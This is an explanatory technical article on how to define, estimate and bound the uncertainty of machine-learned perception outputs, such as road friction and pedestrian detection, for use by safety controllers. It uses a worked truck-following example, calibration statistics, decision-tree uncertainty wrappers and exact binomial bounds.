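# Defining the uncertainty of a data-driven model's output for use in control decisions

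## What does a controller need to know about a model's output?

A controller is the part of a machine that acts on information about the world, for example by braking a truck or steering a drone back to its set height. In many machines, some of that information now comes from a data-driven model, whose behaviour an algorithm derives from data rather than from rules written by engineers, as in conventional software. Such models detect pedestrians in camera images and estimate how slippery a road is. They are sometimes wrong, so engineers attach an uncertainty estimate to the output to express how wrong it may be.

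Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed 186 studies of machines that couple software to physical processes and concluded that no single definition covers the uncertainty in them. Control engineers mostly mean sensor noise and the mismatch between a mathematical model and the real machine. Software engineers often mean incomplete requirements, and in machine learning the word covers prediction confidence and data that differ from the training data. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, instead asks what an agent must know about an uncertain state, and in what form, to act optimally. The answer depends on how the agent weighs risk and how much it knows about its environment, so a definition that suits one controller may mislead another.

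### From the sensor to the brake

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a vehicle that has to keep a safe distance from the one in front, such as a truck in a platoon. A data-driven model uses raw sensor measurements to estimate the friction coefficient of the road under the leading truck, which measures how well its tyres grip. The software adds an uncertainty estimate to that value, and a handling rule then determines whether the value can be passed on unchanged. The simplest rule compares the uncertainty estimate with the acceptable uncertainty, a threshold that engineers fix beforehand. If the estimate is above the threshold, the rule replaces the model's value with a fallback value for the worst case the truck could meet.

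The next component computes a safe distance from whichever friction value it receives. The controller compares that distance with the actual gap, which radar can measure reliably, and brakes before the gap becomes too small. The controller has no access to the original sensor data, so it can account for doubt about the friction value only through the uncertainty estimate and the handling rule.

### Why engineers cannot rule out errors in advance

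According to *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), engineers certify conventional safety software by analysing every path that execution can take through the program and by proving mathematically that the program is correct. Neither practice transfers well to neural networks. A network often passes its input through millions of unstructured intermediate values, which have far too many combinations to analyse, and its training is partly random, so general proofs about the trained network seldom apply.

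It can also be hard to say what a proof should establish. An ordinary program must terminate and must not deadlock. According to the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), it may be unclear what "correct" means for a neural network, even though a network follows a precise sequence of instructions and formal methods apply to it in principle. No engineer can write down which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, so the model learns from examples. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) concludes that engineers can specify the expected behaviour only in part and cannot assure it in every case.

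Testing helps, but it can miss rare failures. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove that if a failure has probability *p* (below one in ten) and testers examine 1/*p* independent cases, the chance that they see no failure is at least e⁻², about 13.5 per cent. For very small *p*, it is close to 37 per cent. A friction model that fails dangerously once in 100,000 cases would therefore get through a test of 100,000 cases without a failure more than a third of the time.

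*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives the example of a cruise control that uses a camera to keep its lane and its distance. Two neural networks interpret the image, and the rest of the system is classical control engineering. The usual methods of proof would work if the networks came with error bounds, but they don't, and their errors can grow in rain and fog. In one simulated scene, the software fails to detect a vehicle on the road.

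ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists such errors, which it calls "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, as a source of risk separate from systematic errors and random hardware errors. In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) argue that engineers need dependable statistical statements about a learned component because they can neither prove nor assume that it is right in any given situation.

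### The safe-distance example

There is an older way to deal with a quantity that nobody knows exactly, which is to assume the worst. For a following truck the worst is a leader with excellent grip, because such a leader stops within a short distance. Traditionally, engineers would fix one high friction value and use it on every road. Groß and colleagues compare this practice with a learned friction estimate, and for the comparison they use a distance rule from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

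$$d_{\text{safe}} = \left[\, v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{acc},F}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + \rho\,a_{\text{acc},F})^2}{2\,a_{\text{brake},F}} - \frac{v_L^2}{2\,a_{\text{brake},L}} \,\right]_+$$

- $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the smallest safe gap between the two trucks.
- $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader.
- $\rho$ is the follower's reaction time, from the moment the leader brakes to the moment the follower does.
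- $a_{\text{acc},F}$ is the follower's highest possible acceleration during that time.
- $a_{\text{brake},F}$ is the deceleration that the follower can guarantee.
- $a_{\text{brake},L}$ is the hardest deceleration that the leader can reach.
- $[\;]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first three terms add up to the distance the follower covers before it stops, on the pessimistic assumption that it is still speeding up when the leader brakes. The last term is the leader's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the leader keeps moving forward while it brakes.

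Friction enters through $a_{\text{brake},L}$. On a level road, a truck's tyres can transfer a force of at most $m\,g\,\mu_L$, where $m$ is the truck's mass, $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu_L$ is the friction coefficient under the leader, so the truck's maximum deceleration is $g\,\mu_L$. Groß and colleagues use the smaller of this value and the deceleration the brake system can deliver. For simplicity, we assume here that friction alone sets the limit and that the follower can guarantee a deceleration of 6 m/s².

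Let both trucks drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a follower acceleration of 2 m/s². The follower needs 2.0 + 0.01 + 34.0 metres to stop, about 36.0 m in all. The leader needs 20² / (2 × 9.81 × $\mu_L$), or roughly 20.4/$\mu_L$ metres, and the formula shrinks to

$$d_{\text{safe}} \approx 36.0 - \frac{20.4}{\mu_L}\ \text{metres.}$$

| Leader's friction | Leader's hardest braking | Leader's stopping distance | Required gap |
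|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.85 m/s² | 25.5 m | 10.5 m |
| 1.1 | 10.79 m/s² | 18.5 m | 17.5 m |

Groß and colleagues use a friction coefficient of 0.8 for dry asphalt and 1.1 as the upper limit of what the leader could encounter. Suppose the model estimates 0.8 when the true value is 1.1. The follower keeps 10.5 m where it needs 17.5 m, and if the leader brakes with full force, the follower hits it at about 9 m/s (33 km/h). The opposite error leaves 7 m of unnecessary space, which reduces road capacity but causes no collision. Estimating friction too low is therefore the failure mode in this example, meaning the type of error that matters for safety.

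The fixed value of 1.1 avoids that failure mode but makes the gap 7 m longer on every dry road. With a reaction time of 0.8 s, which is closer to a human driver's, both gaps grow by 19.5 m and the difference between them is still 7 m.

How severe a worst case to assume is a judgement. If the leader could stop on the spot, the follower would need the full 36.0 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic cannot flow when every driver treats the vehicle ahead as standing still. They want regulators to set reasonable values. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, add that friction coefficients above 1.0 do occur, so any upper limit holds only if something also limits which tyres people fit. Assuming a single worst case for all conditions would be safe, but it would require a gap that no one would tolerate on a summer day. Koopman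 and colleagues calculate that at 25 m/s, a follower on ice behind a leader with very good grip needs a gap of 727 m, compared with about 40 m when both can brake well.

The formula's proof requires the follower to brake less hard than the leader. This holds here (6 against 7.85 m/s²) but fails once the leader's friction coefficient drops below about 0.61. A follower that brakes harder can hit the leader partway through the manoeuvre even when its computed stopping point is behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues extend the formula to cover that case.

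### The statistical terms

A single friction value leads to a single gap. Engineers express doubt about the value with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range the true friction might lie in. If the distribution gives a probability of 5 per cent to all values above 0.9, then 0.9 is the 95 per cent quantile, which means the true value lies at or below 0.9 with a probability of 95 per cent. A truck that uses this quantile instead of the best estimate of 0.8 keeps a gap of 13.4 m instead of 10.5 m. In one case out of twenty, the leader will still grip better than planned.

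Such probabilities usually come from calibration data, which are cases with known answers that engineers keep apart from training and use to measure how often the model errs. A model tends to do better on examples it has trained on, and Kläs warns that uncertainty estimates drawn from those examples can be overconfident. Most formulas for such measurements also assume independent draws, meaning cases whose results carry no information about one another. A thousand friction readings taken within one minute on one road don't meet this assumption, since the same wet patch may distort them all. Readings from different roads on different days come close to meeting it.

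Even with independent draws, the calibration data may by chance contain unusually few errors. The confidence level accounts for this by stating how often a procedure for computing a bound from data gives a true bound. If many teams each collected fresh data and computed an upper bound on the error rate at 99 per cent confidence, about 99 in 100 of those bounds would be true. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call an uncertainty estimate dependable only if it is an upper bound on the error rate, justified at a chosen confidence level.

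Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies among the cases given the same probability. Of all the outputs with a stated 2 per cent risk of being too low, 2 per cent should turn out too low. Calibration alone does not make a probability informative. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help distinguish a dangerous moment from a harmless one.

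An uncertainty estimate can also be a prediction set, which is a range or list of values meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the actual probability that the set contains the true value. If the model gives a range for each road, such as 0.7 to 0.9, and 95 per cent of these ranges include the true friction, the coverage is 95 per cent. Coverage is easy to confuse with the confidence level, which is also a percentage near 100 but refers to repetitions of the whole data collection rather than to individual roads.

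### Design-time and runtime estimates

Engineers can decide how much uncertainty is acceptable once, before the machine goes into service. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for a camera that recognises traffic signs. Analysts decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable and convert this into a probability of missing any single sign. Because each sign appears in many video frames, they can then set a requirement per frame, which is that the model must detect a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of frames within 80 m of the sign. The distance allows for the vehicle's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

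That 95 per cent figure stays the same when it starts to rain. For example, a friction model might err in 0.1 per cent of dry cases and 9.1 per cent of wet ones (the numbers are invented). If a tenth of all cases are wet, its overall error rate is 1 per cent, which is ten times the dry-road rate and about a ninth of the wet-road rate.

Software recomputes a runtime estimate during operation. According to *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), this estimate indicates how far to rely on an output in the current situation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built one for object detection in automated parking. They used a hazard analysis to find the conditions that affect the detector, and linked these conditions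 to data and model uncertainties in a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with conditional probabilities between them. During operation, the software enters the observed conditions into the network and obtains an expected performance and its variance.

Information that does not help a model produce its output may still help a controller judge how far to trust it. Kläs gives the example of a blurred or coarse image. Knowing that the resolution is low does not help identify the object, but it is a good reason to trust the identification less. In simulations by Groß and colleagues, runtime estimates shortened the average gap by up to 29 per cent compared with the fixed worst case.

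A controller that uses an uncertainty estimate also depends on it, and the estimate can be wrong. It is also harder to check than the output itself. Engineers can compare one friction value with the truth, but when an output with a stated risk of 2 per cent turns out wrong, the 2 per cent may still have been correct. Kläs notes that checking it requires a large set of cases. Miao and colleagues tested software that learns in advance which true states could correspond to each camera output, then acts on the riskiest of them during the drive. In 45 simulated scenarios where the original cruise control had violated safety, the corrected one stayed safe in 33, with drives only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They trace the other 12 failures to incomplete sets of possible states.

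Koopman and colleagues object, more basically, that feeding probabilities into the distance formula gives up much of the benefit of having a proof. They would rather prove safety separately for narrow sets of conditions, such as flat dry road, and use probability only to judge which set the vehicle is in. This keeps probabilities out of the proofs, but the truck still needs an estimate of how likely it is to have mistaken ice for wet asphalt.

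### What a definition has to settle

Suppose the truck's software delivers a friction value of 0.8 with "an uncertainty of 1 per cent". The controller cannot yet act sensibly on this because the 1 per cent is ambiguous. It may refer to any deviation from the true friction or only to values that are too low, and a deviation of 0.01 may or may not count. It may also be either a probability of error or the width of a range around 0.8. If it is a width, the range's coverage, meaning the probability that it contains the true friction, is also needed to choose a gap.

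The controller also needs to know which population of cases the figure covers, because an error rate of 1 per cent over a year of driving does not imply 1 per cent on wet roads at night. It needs to know what data the figure is based on, since one error in 100 cases and 1,000 errors in 100,000 give the same rate, but the second estimate is much more reliable. Some of the uncertainty may be noise that no amount of data would remove, and some may be lack of knowledge, for instance about a road surface that never occurred in training. A definition has to specify whether one number includes both.

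Finally, a controller needs to know how errors are spread over time. A model that delivers ten friction values per second produces 36,000 in an hour. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 360 of them are wrong on average. Those could be 360 separate moments of danger or one bad stretch of road lasting 36 seconds, and the controller cannot tell which from the 1 per cent alone.

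## Which error should the uncertainty refer to?

When engineers state the uncertainty of a model's output as a probability, they can choose which event the probability refers to. If the model classifies images, the obvious event is a wrong label, such as a speed limit of 80 when the sign shows 60. If the model estimates a quantity such as friction, its output almost never equals the true value exactly, so engineers have to choose which deviations count as errors.

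Suppose the model predicts a friction coefficient of 0.80, and the true values in such cases follow a normal distribution around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The chance that this one prediction is wrong depends on what counts as wrong:

| What counts as an error | Probability |
|---|---|
| The true friction, rounded to two decimals, is not 0.80 | 90% |
| The true friction differs from 0.80 by more than 0.05, either way | 21% |
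| The true friction is above 0.85 | 11% |
| The true friction is above 0.80 | 50% |

A deviation of 0.05 is 1.25 standard deviations. A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than this in 10.6 per cent of cases, and falls below it by more than this equally often.

For the following truck, only friction above the estimate is dangerous, so half of the 21 per cent consists of harmless errors. The 50 per cent looks alarming but is normal for a good model, since an estimate in the middle of the possible values is too low half the time. Engineers can reduce it by passing on a higher value than the model predicts. Groß and colleagues add a safety margin to the prediction and define the uncertainty as the probability that the true friction exceeds the result:

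$$u = P(\mu > \mu_L) = 1 - F(\mu_L)$$

Here $\mu$ is the true friction, $\mu_L$ is the value the software passes on, and $F(\mu_L)$ is the probability that the true friction is at or below $\mu_L$. With a margin of 0.05, the software passes on 0.85 and the uncertainty is 11 per cent. Raising the margin to 0.09 reduces the uncertainty to about 1 per cent but increases the required gap from 10.5 m to 13.1 m.

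The event can also be a violated safety constraint. In the safe-distance example, the actual gap must be at least as long as the true friction requires. A truck that keeps 12.0 m, the right gap for a friction of 0.85, has an 11 per cent probability of violating this constraint. A truck 20 m behind cannot violate it at any friction up to 1.1, however wrong the estimate is, because 17.5 m is enough even at 1.1.

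Harm is rarer still, because the leader must also brake fully. If that happens in one case in 1,000, independently of the friction error, a truck that keeps 12.0 m collides in roughly one case in 10,000. The size of the error also affects the impact speed. At a gap of 10.5 m, the follower hits the leader at about 15 km/h if the true friction is 0.85 and at 33 km/h if it is 1.1.

### Certainty as a lower bound

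Kläs and Sembach proposed a definition that accounts for how much is known about the model. As Groß and colleagues restate it, certainty is a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, one that the current state of knowledge justifies at a chosen confidence level. Uncertainty is the complement, so 98 per cent certainty means 2 per cent uncertainty.

Suppose a model makes no errors in 100 independent calibration cases. Its observed error rate is zero, but a model that is right only 95.5 per cent of the time would also make no errors in about one of every 100 such sets of cases. At 99 per cent confidence, the certainty is therefore 95.5 per cent and the uncertainty 4.5 per cent. If the same model makes no errors in 1,000 cases, the uncertainty falls to about 0.5 per cent.

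Without any data, the only justified lower bound is zero, and the uncertainty is 100 per cent. Groß and colleagues distinguish this from a failure probability of 100 per cent, which would mean that the failure mode is certainly present. An uncertainty of 100 per cent means that nobody knows whether it is. Because engineers have no representative samples of inputs from outside the conditions a model was built for, Kläs and Sembach assume, as a worst case, that the model's output for such inputs is never correct. A friction model built for public roads would therefore get an uncertainty of 100 per cent on a frozen lake, even if many of its estimates there were good.

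The distinction makes no difference to a rule that only compares the number with a threshold, because the fallback value replaces the output either way. It matters when software uses the number for anything else. If a classifier that answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" were wrong every time, the controller could reverse each answer and always be right. More generally, Valentin points out that even bad predictions can be useful if the distribution of their errors is well understood. But reversing an answer with an uncertainty of 100 per cent gains nothing. The probabilities of "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" also add up to 100 per cent, whereas both answers can have an uncertainty of 100 per cent at once.

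The wording varies even among researchers who work together. The dependable estimates in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, which Kläs co-wrote, are bounds of the same kind, but the paper uses "uncertainty" to mean the likelihood of an incorrect output. In that usage, 100 per cent uncertainty means the output is certain to be incorrect, and only the estimate can reflect a lack of knowledge. The interface specification between model and controller therefore has to define the number as either the error probability or a bound on it.

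### Uncertainty as a spread

In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard reference is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data — Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2008). It defines uncertainty as a parameter, rather than a probability, that describes the spread of the values one could reasonably attribute to a quantity. For the friction estimate of 0.80, this parameter could be the standard deviation, 0.04.

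Metrologists often multiply the standard deviation by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, to obtain a range. With a factor of 2, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.88 and has about a 95 per cent probability of containing the true friction. That percentage depends on assuming a normal distribution, and JCGM warns that it is only as trustworthy as such assumptions.

The guide distinguishes error from uncertainty. An estimate with a large uncertainty can be almost exactly right, and a small uncertainty doesn't guarantee a small error, because the evaluation may have missed a systematic effect. If a dirty lens raises every friction estimate by 0.1, repeated estimates still lie close together, but the truck follows too closely every time.

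An error also requires a well-defined true value. JCGM gives the example of a sheet of material whose thickness varies, so that "the thickness" has no single true value unless the definition specifies where to measure. Friction can likewise differ between the wheels of one truck, so engineers have to decide whether "the leader's friction" means an average or the highest value before they can call an estimate too low.

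The definition by Kläs and Sembach is also deliberately more cautious than the guide's. It uses a lower bound on correctness, whereas JCGM asks for a realistic value and rejects the older practice of inflating uncertainties to be safe. JCGM argues that whoever reports a measurement normally cannot know which direction is safe. Overstating uncertainty can also lead people to buy needlessly expensive instruments or discard good products. Others may need to combine the figure with their own uncertainties, which requires a realistic value. Anyone who wants a safety margin can multiply the uncertainty by a factor afterwards, as long as they state the factor.

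The argument about direction is weak for the truck, because its designers know which direction of error is dangerous. It becomes stronger when a second function uses the same friction estimate, for example to judge how hard the follower itself can brake on that stretch of road. For that function, overestimating friction is dangerous. A spread can serve both functions, while a bound on the probability that the estimate is too low serves only the first.

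Engineers can convert a spread into a probability of error if they know the distribution and the limit. JCGM's introductory *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) calls the full distribution the most complete description of a measured quantity. It also describes how inspectors compare a measurement with a tolerance limit and choose which values to accept so that an accepted item meets the limit with a desired probability. The 11 per cent in the table comes from the same kind of comparison, with a limit of 0.85. A standard deviation of 0.08 and a limit of 0.90 also give 11 per cent, so a controller that receives only the percentage cannot recover the spread.

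### Scores that rank outputs

Many neural networks already deliver a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. A classifier usually computes it with the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs $z_i$ for the possible labels into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two labels and raw outputs of 2 and 0, the higher score is 0.88. Doubling all the raw outputs raises this score to 0.98, but the network still chooses the same labels and makes the same mistakes. The two scores cannot both be the probability that the label is right, and the formula gives no reason to think that either one is.

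Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, give each box a similar score. According to *UTrack* (2024), a paper on tracking objects across video frames, this score correlates with the probability that the object belongs to the stated class. The score estimates that probability only if the detector is calibrated. Even then, it applies only to the class, so a score of 0.97 for a pedestrian does not indicate how far the box may be from the pedestrian's true position.

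Another common measure is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. It measures the spread of the models' answers, which may differ from the spread of possible true values. For example, five friction models trained on the same roads can all return 0.80 on a surface none of them has seen, so their disagreement is zero whatever the true friction is. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries* notes that deep ensembles (ensembles of neural networks) generally come without statistical guarantees.

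*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) combines nine uncertainty measures to decide whether to pass on a classifier's output or withhold it. One of them uses a second classifier as a checker. This measure is 1 when the checker confidently agrees with the label, −1 when it confidently disagrees and 0 when it is undecided. The measure therefore distinguishes a suspected error from a lack of knowledge, but a value of −0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of error.

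Scores like these are good enough to pick the 100 most doubtful images for a person to review, if wrong outputs tend to get worse scores. Even this selection can fail, since Zoppi and colleagues cite a finding that some networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data. A controller that accepts an uncertainty of at most 1 per cent needs a probability, which engineers can estimate by counting how often outputs with a given score were wrong in calibration data.

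### Objects that the model misses

The method of Zoppi and colleagues tries to withhold a classifier's wrong answers, so that the rest of the system receives no answer instead of a wrong one. Suppose a classifier is right in 95 of 100 cases, and the software withholds four of the five wrong answers and, by mistake, six of the right ones. The rest of the system then receives 89 right answers and one wrong answer. In the other ten cases, it can detect that the answer is missing and react, for instance by using a fallback value.

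When an object detector misses an object, the error may go unnoticed. The detector returns a list of objects, each with a score, and a pedestrian it has overlooked is not on the list. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that missed detections therefore have no confidence score. True negatives are also hard to count, because it is not obvious how many non-objects an empty image contains.

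Suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross in front of a camera, and the detector reports 900 of them plus 10 that do not exist. Only 10 of its 910 detections are wrong, so an uncertainty of 1.1 per cent for each detection would be well calibrated. But the detector has also missed 10 per cent of the pedestrians. For this reason, *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) calls a definition of calibration incomplete if it covers only the returned detections.

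Discarding uncertain detections can make the remaining ones look more reliable while causing the vehicle to overlook more people. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) reports that the scores of correct and false detections overlap considerably, so a threshold that removes false detections also removes some correct ones.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats an entirely missed object as a failure that needs separate modelling, because the vehicle may not react and may collide at full speed. One remedy is to define the event for a stretch of road instead of for a detection, for example "there is a road user in the next 30 m of this lane". *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that ordinary detectors cannot supply the probability of such an event, because they learn during training to treat everything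 outside the labelled objects as background and give no explicit uncertainty for those areas.

### The model's output or the vehicle's behaviour

One argument for defining the error by the vehicle's behaviour is that an error in the output may not affect what the vehicle does. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that perception fails too often for a vehicle to make an emergency manoeuvre each time. It proposes a monitor that raises an alarm only when a failure endangers the planned motion. For example, failing to detect a car in the vehicle's own lane would trigger the alarm, but failing to detect a car parked behind a wall would not.

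Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, go further and argue that an uncertainty measure has no meaning of its own, only the meaning it gets from how the rest of the system uses it. They start with a requirement on the whole system:

$$P(C(a) > c) < \alpha$$

Here $a$ is the control command, $C(a)$ is its cost, for instance to safety, and designers choose the limits $c$ and $\alpha$. They use this requirement and data on how the planner and controller respond to work out what the model's uncertainty measure must achieve. This approach can also account for missed objects, as long as the cost reflects what was actually on the road.

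But behaviour is harder to judge than output. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a planned motion or intervenes. Intervening is correct only if the plan would have violated a safety condition. Once the vehicle has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the alternative from recorded data, including how other drivers might have reacted, and the result depends on their simulation. An error in a friction estimate is easier to establish because measuring the road can reveal it whatever the truck did.

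A figure for behaviour, such as the collision rate, also depends on traffic and on the other software. The collision rate of one in 10,000 was based on the leader braking fully in one case in 1,000. If the leader brakes fully ten times as often, the collision rate is ten times as high, even though the friction model has not changed. A new planner can also change the collision rate, but the error rate of the friction estimate stays the same as long as the model is used on the same roads.

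For the truck, engineers can define the error at the model's output and still derive it from the behaviour they want. The required gap grows with the leader's friction, so the friction value can make the gap too short only if it is too low. If all other inputs are exact or worst-case values, as Groß and colleagues assume, the probability of violating the constraint is no higher than the probability that the friction value is too low.

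With several uncertain inputs, this reasoning becomes overly cautious. If the leader's friction and the follower's braking power each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 2 per cent. The gap may still be long enough in many of those cases, because a cautious value for one input can offset an error in the other. Groß and colleagues therefore suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying the handling rule to the safe distance itself.

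Both kinds of error in pedestrian detection can be dangerous, since a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision and a false detection can cause sudden braking in front of other traffic. Salako and Muhammad therefore give missed alarms and false alarms separate probabilities. The probability of a missed pedestrian is most useful to a controller if it refers to the stretch of road the vehicle is about to enter.

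## How is a probability of error estimated and bounded?

Once engineers have defined what counts as an error, they can run the model on calibration data and count how often errors occur. A single count over all cases gives every output the same uncertainty, whether the input comes from sunshine or fog. The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, counts errors separately under different conditions and turns each count into an upper bound on the probability of error. The wrapper is software placed around a finished model, which it treats as a black box. It can use information that the model does not receive, such as the reading of a rain sensor.

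A wrapper separates three sources of uncertainty. Model fit covers the errors a model makes even on good inputs of the kind it was built for, for instance because it had too little training data. Input quality covers the additional errors from rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Scope compliance concerns use outside the intended conditions, such as when a car with a traffic-sign model for German roads crosses into France.

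Each source of uncertainty needs its own kind of evidence. Ordinary testing shows the errors due to model fit, and comparing error rates across conditions shows the effect of input quality. Every output counts as wrong when the model is used outside its scope, so the wrapper estimates only how likely such use is.

### The decision tree

To account for input quality, engineers list the factors that could affect the model and choose a way to measure each one. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* describes a wrapper for a traffic-sign classifier with nine such factors, including haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. An algorithm arranges the factors in a decision tree, a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions. At each branch, it chooses the question that best separates the model's right outputs from its wrong ones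 in the training data. Every path ends in a leaf, which represents a combination of conditions such as "dry, daylight, clean lens". Each path in the traffic-sign tree has at most eight questions, so an expert can read the tree and object to any question that makes no sense.

The error rates in the training data are unreliable because the algorithm has looked for groups with few errors, and some of those groups have few errors only by chance. Engineers therefore send separate calibration data through the finished tree and count the errors again. They also remove branches until every leaf holds enough cases, at least 200 in the traffic-sign wrapper.

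All inputs in a leaf of a decision tree get the same uncertainty, so the uncertainty can jump at the border between two leaves. If a pedestrian detector's tree splits on whether the pedestrian is within 15 m, a change from 14.9 to 15.1 m may change the uncertainty considerably. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* compares five ways to smooth these jumps. Random forests, which average over many trees, gave the most promising probabilities, but they take more computing time and are harder to interpret.

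### From a count to an upper bound

Suppose the truck's friction model has a wrapper, and its leaf for "dry, daylight, clean lens" holds 2,000 independent calibration cases. In 4 of them, the true friction was above the value that the software passed on. The estimated error probability is 4/2,000, or 0.2 per cent, but another 2,000 cases might have contained 8 errors. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, allows for this. It is the error probability $p_U$ that solves

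$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

- $n$ is the number of independent cases in the leaf.
- $k$ is the number of errors among them.
- $\delta$ is 1 minus the confidence level, so 0.05 for 95 per cent.

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if each case has probability $p_U$ of error. With 4 errors in 2,000 cases, the bound is about 0.46 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that error rate, a set of 2,000 cases would contain about nine errors on average, and only one set in 20 would contain four or fewer. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the bound rises to about 0.74 per cent. The average would then be about 15 errors, and only one set in 1,000 would contain four or fewer.

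The higher confidence level makes sense because a tree has many leaves. If a tree has 50 leaves and each leaf's bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, two or three of the bounds may be false. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the chance that any of the 50 bounds is false is at most 5 per cent.

Approximating the bound can be dangerous because the result can be too low. A common textbook formula, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the estimate, gives 0.51 per cent instead of 0.74 per cent. For a leaf without any errors, it gives a bound of zero.

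Suppose the leaf for rain at night holds only 300 cases, all without errors. The exact upper bound on its error probability is 2.3 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. If the acceptable uncertainty is 1 per cent, the truck uses the model's friction value on a dry day and the fallback value in rain at night. It does so even though all the observed errors happened on dry roads, because 300 cases are too few to show at that confidence that the error probability on rainy nights is within the limit.

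### Adding the scope check

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine the bound from testing with the scope check as follows:

$$u = u_{\text{in}}\,(1-p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $u_{\text{in}}$ is the bound for inputs within the scope, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that the current input lies outside it. The second term is not multiplied by an error rate because the model is assumed to be always wrong outside the scope. If the leaf bound $u_{\text{in}}$ is 0.74 per cent and $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.05 per cent, the total uncertainty is 0.79 per cent.

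In their example, a component may overlook at most 0.2 per cent of stop signs without giving a warning, at a confidence level of 99.99 per cent. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149, although 0.2 per cent of the images would be 200. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.05 per cent, for instance because redesigned signs may have appeared, about 0.15 per cent is left for the test, and the component may miss only about 105 signs.

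Statistics alone are seldom enough to estimate $p_{\text{out}}$. Kläs and colleagues suggest combining records of where vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed with pessimistic expert judgements. The total is therefore only as cautious as those judgements, whatever the leaf's confidence level.

During operation, a scope check can compare the vehicle's GPS position with the borders of the intended region, which gives a yes or no. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) derives a graded value instead. The software collects a batch of recent inputs and measures how far its distribution differs from that of the training data. It then looks up the expected error rate on a curve fitted beforehand to batches with known shares of wrong outputs. This also works for changes that no map shows. But the software needs a full batch, about 140 samples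 in one simulated driving example, so a truck would detect a frozen lake only after some delay. The curve also gives only an average error rate, without an upper bound or confidence level.

### Estimates from inside the model

Many models can estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs. An ensemble does this by measuring how much its members disagree. A Bayesian neural network has probability distributions instead of fixed weights, so repeated runs on the same input give different outputs, and the spread of those outputs indicates the uncertainty.

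Such estimates can distinguish between two inputs that fall into the same leaf of a wrapper. An unfamiliar road surface may make the members of an ensemble disagree even if the engineers never listed road surfaces as a factor. But the spread of their outputs is not calculated from a count of errors, so it gives no bound at a stated confidence level. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, write that engineers can correct a model's own scores with fresh data, but the corrected scores still don't reflect information that the model does not receive.

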